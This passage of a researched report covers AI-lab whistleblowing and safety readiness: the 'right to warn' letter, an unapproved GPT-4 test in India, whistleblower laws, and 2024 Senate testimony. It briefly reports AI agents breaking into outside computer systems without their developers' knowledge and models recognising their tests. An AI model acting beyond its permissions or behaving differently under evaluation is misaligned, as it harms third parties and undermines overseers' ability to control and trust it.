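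3. It will support open criticism, so that staff may also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle by releasing its former staff from non-disparagement terms. Anonymous reporting would take money and effort, but large companies in other industries already run hotlines. The fourth principle was much more demanding because it required companies to tolerate the publication of their secrets. The signatories limited it by agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, before going public. Until then, they thought employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

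A company could object that the fourth principle lets an angry employee decide when a process has failed. Publishing information about a dangerous capability or a security weakness could also help an attacker, causing the harm the employee hopes to prevent. A colleague at OpenAI criticised the letter partly over confidentiality. The signatories answered that an independent organisation with expertise could receive the information privately, but no such organisation had a formal role at the labs in 2024.

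Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of any lab to sign under his own name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

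The anonymous signatures show that some OpenAI employees were still afraid, or at least cautious, after Altman's apology. They also limit the letter's value as evidence, because readers cannot tell what those six people's jobs let them see. The letter contains no allegation about a particular model, test or decision, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* expressed doubts on this point. The confidentiality agreements may explain the gap, but the letter gives little idea of what staff would warn the public about, though it makes a strong case for letting them do so.

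Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI. In a statement to The Washington Post, he said the company and others had adopted a "move fast and break things" approach, which was the opposite of what such a powerful and poorly understood technology needed.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology", according to Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*. OpenAI also pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff and its new Safety and Security Committee, which then included Altman. Its reply neither accepted nor rejected any of the four principles. Google and Anthropic did not reply to the Post before it published, and Google declined to comment to the Times.

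### The GPT-4 test in India

In June 2024, Kokotajlo made one claim that others could check. He told The New York Times that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 before a joint safety board had approved it. OpenAI released GPT-4 publicly in March 2023.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a later account of its safety policies, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use inside another product, such as Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft also said the companies had put GPT-4 through this process. That may be true of the public launch, but it does not show whether the review came before every use of the model on real people.

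Kokotajlo did not work on Bing and said he was relying on what others had told him. He also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, then did nothing to prevent a wider release. A secondhand account like this deserves caution, but he named a company, a model, a country and a procedure, so it could be checked against Microsoft's records.

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told the Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. In February 2023, when Semafor asked about disturbing conversations with Bing's new chatbot, Microsoft had said that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That statement is consistent with Shaw's denial, but it could also be true if Microsoft added GPT-4 to the trial after it began.

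Microsoft later reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam. The site places the confirmation after a 2026 magazine investigation, but that date is doubtful because a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey already treated the test as fact by 2025, according to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, also points to a confirmation that somebody at Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval.

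Kokotajlo was therefore right on the point that Microsoft had denied. Nobody has shown that Shaw lied, and he may have passed on a mistaken answer from an engineering team. Still, an outsider who trusted the company's first statement over Kokotajlo's secondhand account would have been wrong.

OpenAI's responsibility is less clear, because Microsoft ran the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, but also that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the people who gave the advice did not tell the leadership, or gave it before Microsoft had decided to run the test.

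OpenAI's board then learned of the lapse by accident. Tasha McCauley, the director who later testified in Musk's lawsuit, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI then, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Hagey reports that in the same winter, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes worked.

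The Indian test caused no known serious harm, and GPT-4 was far from AGI. A Microsoft executive wrote in February 2023 that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year without complaints of this kind, then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some. A review might have caught the strange behaviour earlier. For readiness, it matters more that the companies had agreed on a check before deployment, one of them skipped it, and the people with the power to object found out late or not at all. A lab deploying a far more dangerous model would need a similar check to work.

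### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's contracts could stop employees from telling federal authorities about wrongdoing. The complaint was narrower than the one in the June letter and had a firmer legal basis. An SEC rule forbids anyone to obstruct people who want to report possible breaches of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

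The whistleblowers alleged that the ban on criticism had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that staff had to keep the agreements secret, even from regulators, and give up the financial rewards that Congress had created to encourage people to report.

The SEC could act against OpenAI even though it was a private company. In September 2023 the agency had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. Monolith's agreements still let employees report to the SEC. OpenAI's went further if, as the whistleblowers alleged, they also restricted reporting.

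OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that OpenAI had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Even if both statements accurately described OpenAI's practice in July 2024, the earlier agreements could still have broken the law. The SEC does not normally confirm whether it is investigating a complaint, so its silence is not evidence for either side.

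Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa who has worked on whistleblower law for decades, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked for OpenAI's current employment and departure agreements and for evidence that employees could now go to federal authorities without the company's permission.

### What protects an employee who speaks now

In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which allows employees to report problems through internal channels, including the anonymous hotline, and to make protected disclosures to government agencies. The same month Anthropic added commitments to its Responsible Scaling Policy to let staff report breaches of that policy anonymously and not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation but does not specifically address catastrophic risks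 from AI. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

An employee who relies on a company policy depends on the employer to apply it fairly, and the employer can rewrite it. Publishing the policy helps somewhat, because reporters and former staff can compare the text with what happened. OpenAI's exit agreements lasted for years partly because nobody outside the company could read them.

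California gave some of these promises legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which includes the leading labs. A company may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

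Under SB 53, companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. These requirements resemble part of the letter's second principle. They also address the problem McCauley encountered, when a director learned only by chance that a review had been skipped.

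The Act covers fewer people and fewer kinds of speech than the letter asked for. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may not be covered. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists, and it offers little protection for public posts like Leike's thread.

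SB 53 might make a difference in a case like the Indian test. In 2022 the joint safety board was a private arrangement, so Microsoft broke no AI law when it skipped the review. The Act now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to review a model before it reaches users and then skips the review, a covered employee can report that as a breach of the Act. The employee's protection depends partly on how precisely the company words its promises.

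From 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects people who report a breach they learned of through their work from dismissal and other retaliation. In some circumstances it also protects those who go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but would have trouble enforcing European employment rights against an American employer. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but British law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to somebody's health or safety, even if their employer has not broken a law.

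No U.S. federal law specifically covers AI whistleblowers. Grassley and five senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May, and the House of Representatives has a companion bill, H.R. 3460, according to LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1792*. The Senate bill would protect staff who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology, like the weak access controls that Saunders described at OpenAI. The second includes breaches of federal law and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Covering those failures would fill the gap that the letter's signatories complained about, because employees would be protected when they report dangers that are not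 illegal.

Under the bill, staff could take such reports to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains, and workers who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and double their lost pay. Like SB 53, the bill would not generally protect people who go to the press. Senator Chuck Grassley's office has linked it to the severance and non-disclosure agreements that AI companies allegedly used, which the office says discourage disclosures to the government. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, to support it.

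The bill has bipartisan sponsors but has made little progress. In June 2026 Legisletter still listed its introduction and referral to committee, both on 15 May 2025, as the latest action, and PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed no hearings or other committee work. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

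## William Saunders and Helen Toner before the US Senate, September 2024

On 17 September 2024, four former technology company insiders testified before the US Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024), and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. Blumenthal put the witnesses under oath, which adds some weight to their factual claims but not to their predictions.

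William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI on the alignment team that became Superalignment, and Jan Leike managed him for much of that time. He resigned in February 2024. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023 and now worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, had helped introduce model cards, which document what an AI model is for and how well it works. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023.

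Sam Altman had testified to the same subcommittee in 2023, and Hawley read some of his testimony to Toner. Altman had said that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts and improved its behaviour. Hawley asked whether this was accurate. Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the open questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). After security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalled Altman's assurances.

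### The gap between the labs and the public

Toner thought insiders and the public differed most over AGI. People in Washington often treated it as science fiction or marketing, while researchers at the labs were planning for it. She attributed the researchers' confidence to more than ten years of steady progress. ChatGPT's builders saw it as one step in that progress, though it may have looked like a single leap from outside.

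The same people expected the technology to be dangerous. In a footnote to her written testimony, Toner quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. She also quoted Altman's description of the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". Yet the companies often told policymakers that it was too early to regulate because the science of AI safety was so young. Toner thought the young science was a reason to regulate. She told the senators that if nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a system is, the public has little reason to accept that companies under heavy commercial pressure are being careful enough.

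Toner, a former director with many contacts in the labs, is a good witness to what their staff believe, but the staff may be wrong. People who think AGI is close are more likely to take jobs building it, so a lab's workforce is not a neutral sample of expert opinion. Toner's charge of inconsistency does not depend on the staff being right, because if a company's leaders believe they may be building something catastrophic, it is fair to ask whether their precautions match that belief.

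Two of the other witnesses cared less about AGI. Mitchell, a specialist in evaluating AI, said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for a machine. She suggested building systems for particular tasks, which would be easier to analyse and control. Harris had spent time among researchers who feared that AI would eliminate humanity. He was unsure whether he agreed, but he found that they wanted almost the same policies as people worried about faked videos or discrimination, including licensing and legal liability for AI companies.

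Hawley also asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. She said that depended entirely on how fast its research moved. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong. Her answer implies that readiness depends on whether precautions keep pace with capabilities, so someone who expects slow progress could accept everything she reported and still not be very worried.

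### The three-year forecast

In his prepared statement, Saunders said it was plausible that somebody could build AGI "in as little as three years". When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders said he had put the odds of a catastrophically dangerous system appearing within about three years at 10% or more, though he expected it would probably take longer. He said many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms, and that he had not felt comfortable working for an organisation that would not do as much as it could to prepare for that possibility.

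The two statements are about different things, because a system could be catastrophically dangerous without being able to do most jobs. The later one also clarifies why he thought OpenAI should prepare for AGI by 2027 even if it probably wouldn't arrive by then, just as an engineer would not ignore a 10% chance that a bridge will collapse.

Saunders cited o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, as evidence of rapid progress. As a teenager he had trained for years for an international computer science competition, and he said that OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal. This overstated the result OpenAI had announced. A version of o1 with extra training in programming had placed around the middle of the field under the contest's rules. It passed the gold medal threshold only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 answers per problem, compared with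 50 for human contestants. OpenAI reported a gold-medal score within the normal limits less than a year later, in August 2025.

Saunders had warned of AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own, and by 2026 this danger had become much more concrete. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August 2026 because it feared hackers could use it to outrun human defenders. OpenAI's agents had also broken into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. These events support his claim that dangerous abilities could arrive quickly, although they do not show that AGI has arrived.

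Saunders's 10% estimate no longer looks unusual for someone close to OpenAI. In 2026 Paul Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. His estimate is more alarming because it is for the disaster itself, while Saunders's was only for a system capable of causing one. But both are personal judgements, and agreement between two people who worked on alignment at the same company is weak confirmation.

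### A model that could help plan a biological threat

Saunders's statement about biology was factual, and OpenAI had already published the evidence for it. In the safety report that accompanied o1, the company wrote that the model could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. It therefore rated the model's risk in this area as "medium", the highest rating at which its Preparedness Framework allowed release. OpenAI also said that the model did not enable non-experts to create such threats, because they would still need laboratory skills that it could not replace. Saunders mentioned the help to experts but left out the company's statement about non-experts.

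He also feared that OpenAI's hurried testing would miss dangerous abilities in later models. When Blumenthal asked about Leike's resignation, Saunders said he thought the company was not ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons, which the Preparedness Framework would rate "high". OpenAI would first need security good enough to prevent anyone from stealing such a model, and then a way to let people use it for many good purposes without helping the few who wanted a weapon. He pointed out that every existing system was vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user gets the model to ignore its restrictions.

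OpenAI reached that point ten months later. In July 2025 it began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as "high" in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards for similar reasons in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Saunders was right about how soon the problem would arrive, but both companies released their models with stronger protections, which counts against his fear that a lab would fail to notice the danger.

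The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The delay to Astra suggests that OpenAI can recognise a dangerous ability, at least in hacking, and will sometimes hold back a product because of it. But the tests have become harder to trust as models get better at recognising them, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's tests are as thorough as they were before it reorganised the staff who run them.

### The GPT-4o tests

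Saunders and Toner both said that launch dates could determine how much safety work a company did. Saunders said that OpenAI told customers it would ship by a certain date, and staff then had to fit the safety work into the remaining time, subject to "office politics". Toner gave the example of a safety team that receives a product two weeks before launch and has to make it as good as it can, though she did not claim to be describing a particular incident at OpenAI.

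Senator Blumenthal asked Toner what she had seen on the board that made her call internal guardrails fragile. She cited two cases. In the first, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the joint safety board, and she said the test reached tens of thousands of users. In the second, OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before a Google event that it knew might upstage the launch. Toner had left the board six months earlier, and she relied on concerns that people inside the company had raised. Saunders had also left OpenAI by then.

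The main account of the GPT-4o tests is a Washington Post investigation from July 2024. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the May launch date, and the testers did the work in a single week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe, and concluded that "we basically failed at the process".

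A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the Post a more favourable account. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Anticipating the problem, he spoke to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o the team had already tested. The team held dry runs, hired evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he said. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch was stressful, and promised more time in future.

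Both sides accept that the tests took one week but disagree about whether that was enough. The fallback plan does not settle the question, because it would help only if the tests were good enough to find a problem. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. They were upset mainly because OpenAI was treating a safety check as a formality, which matters more for later models than for this one.

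GPT-4o did pass. In August 2024 OpenAI published a safety report that rated the model low on three of the framework's four risks, including biology and cybersecurity, and medium on persuasion. Ten days after the hearing, The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to its sources, early results from incomplete data had suggested the model was safe to release, but a fuller analysis after the launch found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. If the sources are right, the rushed tests underestimated the model's persuasive ability, which was not one of the catastrophic abilities that worried Saunders most.

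A company can end up in this position without anyone deciding to neglect safety. Harris recalled a colleague at Facebook who avoided teams like his because their successes were things that did not happen, which made for a poor performance review. Mitchell said that people who worked on safety and ethics were promoted more slowly, and so rarely became the leaders who set a company's norms. Toner praised the people doing this work and said that staff at several companies had told her they wanted outside rules to help them slow down. The witnesses came from three companies and described much the same incentives at each, which makes the pattern more credible but does not show how badly it affected any one launch.

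### OpenAI's reply to five senators

Eight weeks before the hearing, four Democratic senators and Angus King of Maine, an independent, wrote to Altman about reports like the Post's. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by 13 August. The questions included whether outside experts could test OpenAI's models before release, how the company protected them from theft, and whether it would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research.

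Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) quotes him as saying the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". He also cited the Safety and Security Committee, which was still reviewing OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI had already been criticized because, according to people close to the Superalignment team who spoke to Fortune (2024), the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing resources the company had secured. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had promised at least 20% of those resources to "AI safety over a multi-year period". He said the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that OpenAI was still keeping it.

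The original announcement partly supports Kwon, since OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute. But it reserved the computing power for superintelligence alignment, a much narrower subject than AI safety. Kwon's wording, unlike that of 2023, allowed OpenAI to count the computing power it spent on making the current version of ChatGPT refuse harmful requests. OpenAI would have had to do much of that work anyway to sell the product. Kwon's letter also gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far, although the senators had asked for the actual percentage if the company did not intend to keep its promise.

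Kwon's answer about former employees was also narrower than the question. The senators had asked OpenAI to give up any other power to punish staff who criticised it, such as excluding them from share sales. Kwon repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, but he did not address share sales.

OpenAI conceded more on outside testing. The senators had asked it to make its next foundation model available to government agencies before release. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to that model. By the hearing, the institute had announced agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Toner welcomed them but said their value would depend on what the testers got access to and when.

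### Access controls and Aschenbrenner's memo

The senators had also asked whether OpenAI's employees had ever raised concerns about its cybersecurity. Kwon replied that staff had ways to raise concerns, but did not say whether any had. Saunders then told the subcommittee how easily engineers could have stolen the company's models. He said access controls were weak because one of OpenAI's goals was to maintain "research velocity", and it was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that made extra work for researchers or slowed them down.

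This is his most serious factual claim, and it is hard for outsiders to check. He gave no dates and did not describe the vulnerabilities, perhaps because the details could have helped an attacker. An engineer with the relevant permissions is well placed to know what he could have done, but not whether the company would have caught him doing it. OpenAI may also have fixed the problems after he left in February 2024. The day before the hearing, it published the Safety and Security Committee's recommendations, which included stronger security.

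Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint from inside the company. He worked on the Superalignment team until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said that in 2023 he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign states from stealing its models or key research secrets. He said several colleagues and managers found the memo helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to two board members.

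Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's leaders were angry that he had gone to the board, and that human resources gave him a formal warning. He claimed that someone there called his worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. OpenAI dismissed him the following year, saying he had leaked information. By his account, the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had checked for sensitive material and then shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He also said the company told him it would have given him a warning instead of firing him if not for his memo to the board.

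OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of OpenAI's security, particularly his account of an incident that she said the company had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined.

She was referring to a breach that the newspaper had just revealed. Early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from staff discussions about the design of its technology, but not from the systems where it builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data was involved. The five senators cited this report when they asked how OpenAI kept foreign adversaries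 from stealing its work.

The two accounts do not fit together well, since Aschenbrenner said the incident came after his memo and OpenAI said it came before his arrival. They may have meant different incidents. The memo, the written warning and the dismissal letter would settle much of this, but none is public. He may also have broken the company's confidentiality rules and been treated less leniently because he had annoyed his managers. Both sides have obvious motives for their accounts, he to blame his dismissal on his principles and OpenAI to deny that it punished him for a security warning.

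Whatever the reason for his dismissal, his complaint supports Saunders's. They worked on the same team, so they may have influenced each other, but the 2023 breach is separate evidence that OpenAI's protections could fail. In that breach an outsider read messages, whereas Saunders described insiders who could have copied the models themselves. OpenAI later tightened its controls considerably. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects and was keeping some of its technology on computers without an internet connection. These changes suggest that OpenAI came to think its earlier protections were inadequate, but by then it was worried about foreign rivals, and we can infer little from them about what Saunders could have done in 2023.

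### No method for controlling AGI

Saunders said that no one knows how to keep AGI safe and controlled. This is a claim about the whole field, so one convincing method would refute it. He recalled that the Superalignment team had to work things out as it went along, which he called "a terrifying prospect when catastrophic harm is possible".

Nobody had produced such a method by the autumn of 2026, when Christiano joined OpenAI's board still worried about the industry's progress. But near the end of the hearing, Saunders said he believed people could work out how to make the technology safe. He was more worried that companies would wait until the last minute, when they had already invested billions of dollars in a system and its safety was still in doubt.

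Saunders wanted Congress to write the rules in advance. Companies would test their models for specified dangerous abilities and face new requirements only if the tests found them. The labs' own safety frameworks already took this approach, but he wanted it to have the force of law. He also asked for third-party testing before and after release, and for an independent oversight body like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. He and Toner both denied that such rules would hand the lead to China. Toner said Chinese developers faced heavy regulation of their own and had limited access to advanced chips. Saunders said a lead was worth little if a foreign government could steal the models, and that a disaster could damage the whole industry, as Chernobyl had damaged nuclear power.

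Saunders extended his doubts about OpenAI's readiness to the rest of the industry, because every lab had an incentive to put rapid development first. He had seen the effects of that incentive at OpenAI, but he had not worked at the other frontier labs, so his claims about them were inferences.

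## Miles Brundage's statement that no lab is ready, October 2024

Five weeks after the Senate hearing, on 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he would leave OpenAI that Friday. He had joined more than six years earlier as a research scientist on the policy team, later led policy research, and finally became Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the executives and the board. In the post explaining his decision, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either.

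Like Saunders, Brundage was judging companies where he had never worked. He needed little inside knowledge for this, because a lab ready for AGI would need a method for controlling it, and no lab claimed to have one. He knew much more about OpenAI. He had already told its executives and board "a fair amount" about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were, but he did not list those gaps in the post, so outsiders did not learn most of his reasons.

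### What he meant by "ready"

Brundage thought the term AGI was overloaded and that it encouraged people to think in yes-or-no terms. His team had been working on a scale of levels of AI instead. By "ready for AGI", he roughly meant being able to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern" AI systems as they become more capable.

A lab might be ready in this sense for the model it sells today but not for the one it is training, and it has to prepare again each time its models improve. Brundage also distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle powerful systems from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes governments' ability to regulate companies like OpenAI. His definition helps in deciding what to examine, but he set no threshold for readiness, so a critic could call almost any company unready because it was weak in one respect.

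### The two qualifications

Many readers saw Brundage's sentence quoted alone. Futurism called him "unequivocal", and Marketing AI Institute introduced the sentence as his "parting message". He was unequivocal that no lab was ready at the time, but he qualified the statement immediately afterwards.

Brundage did not think his statement was controversial among OpenAI's leaders. He thanked Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, among others, for comments on drafts of the post. He stressed that the views were his own, so the thanks do not prove that the two agreed with him, but they had a chance to object before he published. Altman had conceded something similar in May, when he told Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

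Brundage also wrote that being ready now is a different question from being on track to be ready at the relevant time. Suppose a company needs ten safeguards to run AGI safely, and AGI is five years away. Lab A has four safeguards and adds two a year, so it will have all ten in three years. Lab B has seven but adds only one every two years, so it will take six years. Neither lab is ready today, and only Lab A is on track, even though Lab B has more safeguards now. If AGI is two years away instead, each lab will have only eight safeguards when it arrives, so Lab A will be off track too, even though its pace hasn't changed.

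Real labs are harder to judge, because nobody can list every safeguard they need. One may be an alignment method that nobody has invented yet, and a company cannot plan when that will happen.

Brundage did not say whether OpenAI was more like Lab A or Lab B. He thought this depended on how its safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how AI capabilities developed and how difficult safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. Leike and Saunders had been more pessimistic, since both doubted that OpenAI was on course.

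### Why he left and how OpenAI responded

Brundage called the position "essentially my dream job" but said he was leaving because he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased. He also thought he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI and could do more about the world's readiness from outside.

Brundage's complaint about publishing drew the most attention. Fortune (2024) reported that he accused OpenAI of increasingly restricting what he could say in published research. His own account was milder. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people examined its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He had not always agreed with the company's review of research. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of its policies, but the limits had "become too much" for him. Like Kokotajlo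 two months earlier, Brundage thought publishing had become difficult, but he did not accuse anyone of suppressing particular findings.

Brundage thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the financial conflicts of interest, and he was sure that his own analysis had contained some bias despite his efforts. The same concern applies to every speaker who still works at a lab. But leaving meant he would lose some access to information about the newest systems.

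Brundage reported the end of the AGI Readiness team but did not list it among his reasons for leaving. Its former economic research group moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. OpenAI spread the remaining staff across other teams, and some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Josh Achiam was building. Obsolete's *End of an Era* and Rafieyan's *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI* reported the resignation and the breakup together, but Brundage did not say which decision came first, and OpenAI may have closed the team because he was leaving. AGI Readiness was the second team preparing for much more capable AI that OpenAI had closed in five months, after Superalignment.

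OpenAI treated Brundage's departure as friendly. It offered his next organisation funding, API credits and early access to its models, and promised not to review his publications in advance. A company trying to silence a critic would be unlikely to make that promise, but the money could still have made him dependent on OpenAI, so he postponed deciding whether to accept the offer.

Although Brundage said no lab was ready, he still recommended taking a job at OpenAI in most cases, particularly in safety and security. He reasoned that staff shape the company's culture and that regulation leaves many decisions to them.

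### What Krueger, Campbell and Adler said

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had left five months before Brundage, who was her manager, according to The Mainstream. She announced her resignation on X on 22 May 2024. Business Insider quoted her as saying that she had resigned on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, and that she shared their concerns. That timing makes her decision more independent of theirs than if she had resigned after hearing the news.

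Krueger wanted OpenAI to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and enforcement of its own policies. She also wanted it to use its own technology more carefully and to do more about AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment. Most of her list concerns governance, and much of it would matter even if nobody built AGI. OpenAI's use of its own technology became a more urgent issue in 2026, when its agents broke into outside computer systems. Fortune (2024) also read her as suggesting that the company was sowing divisions among its teams. Outsiders would find that hard to check, whereas missing documentation or an unenforced policy should leave a trace in the company's files.

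Rosie Campbell, who later testified in Musk's lawsuit, left OpenAI in late 2024 after almost three and a half years. She had worked closely with Brundage on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities and rules for AI agents. In a farewell message to colleagues, which she then published, she wrote that after his departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team, she could not see a place for herself to continue that work at OpenAI and could pursue the company's mission more effectively elsewhere. Her message shows that moving staff to other teams did not preserve everyone's work.

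The message may also explain why the press report of her testimony said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI planned to disband Superalignment. The team that closed that autumn was her own, so she or the reporter may have confused the two teams.

Campbell was grateful to OpenAI for supporting unusual policy research, but some of the previous year's changes and the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture had unsettled her. She reminded her colleagues that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and asked them to take seriously the possibility that their current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems they thought could arrive within the decade. Like Brundage, she left open whether OpenAI would be ready in time.

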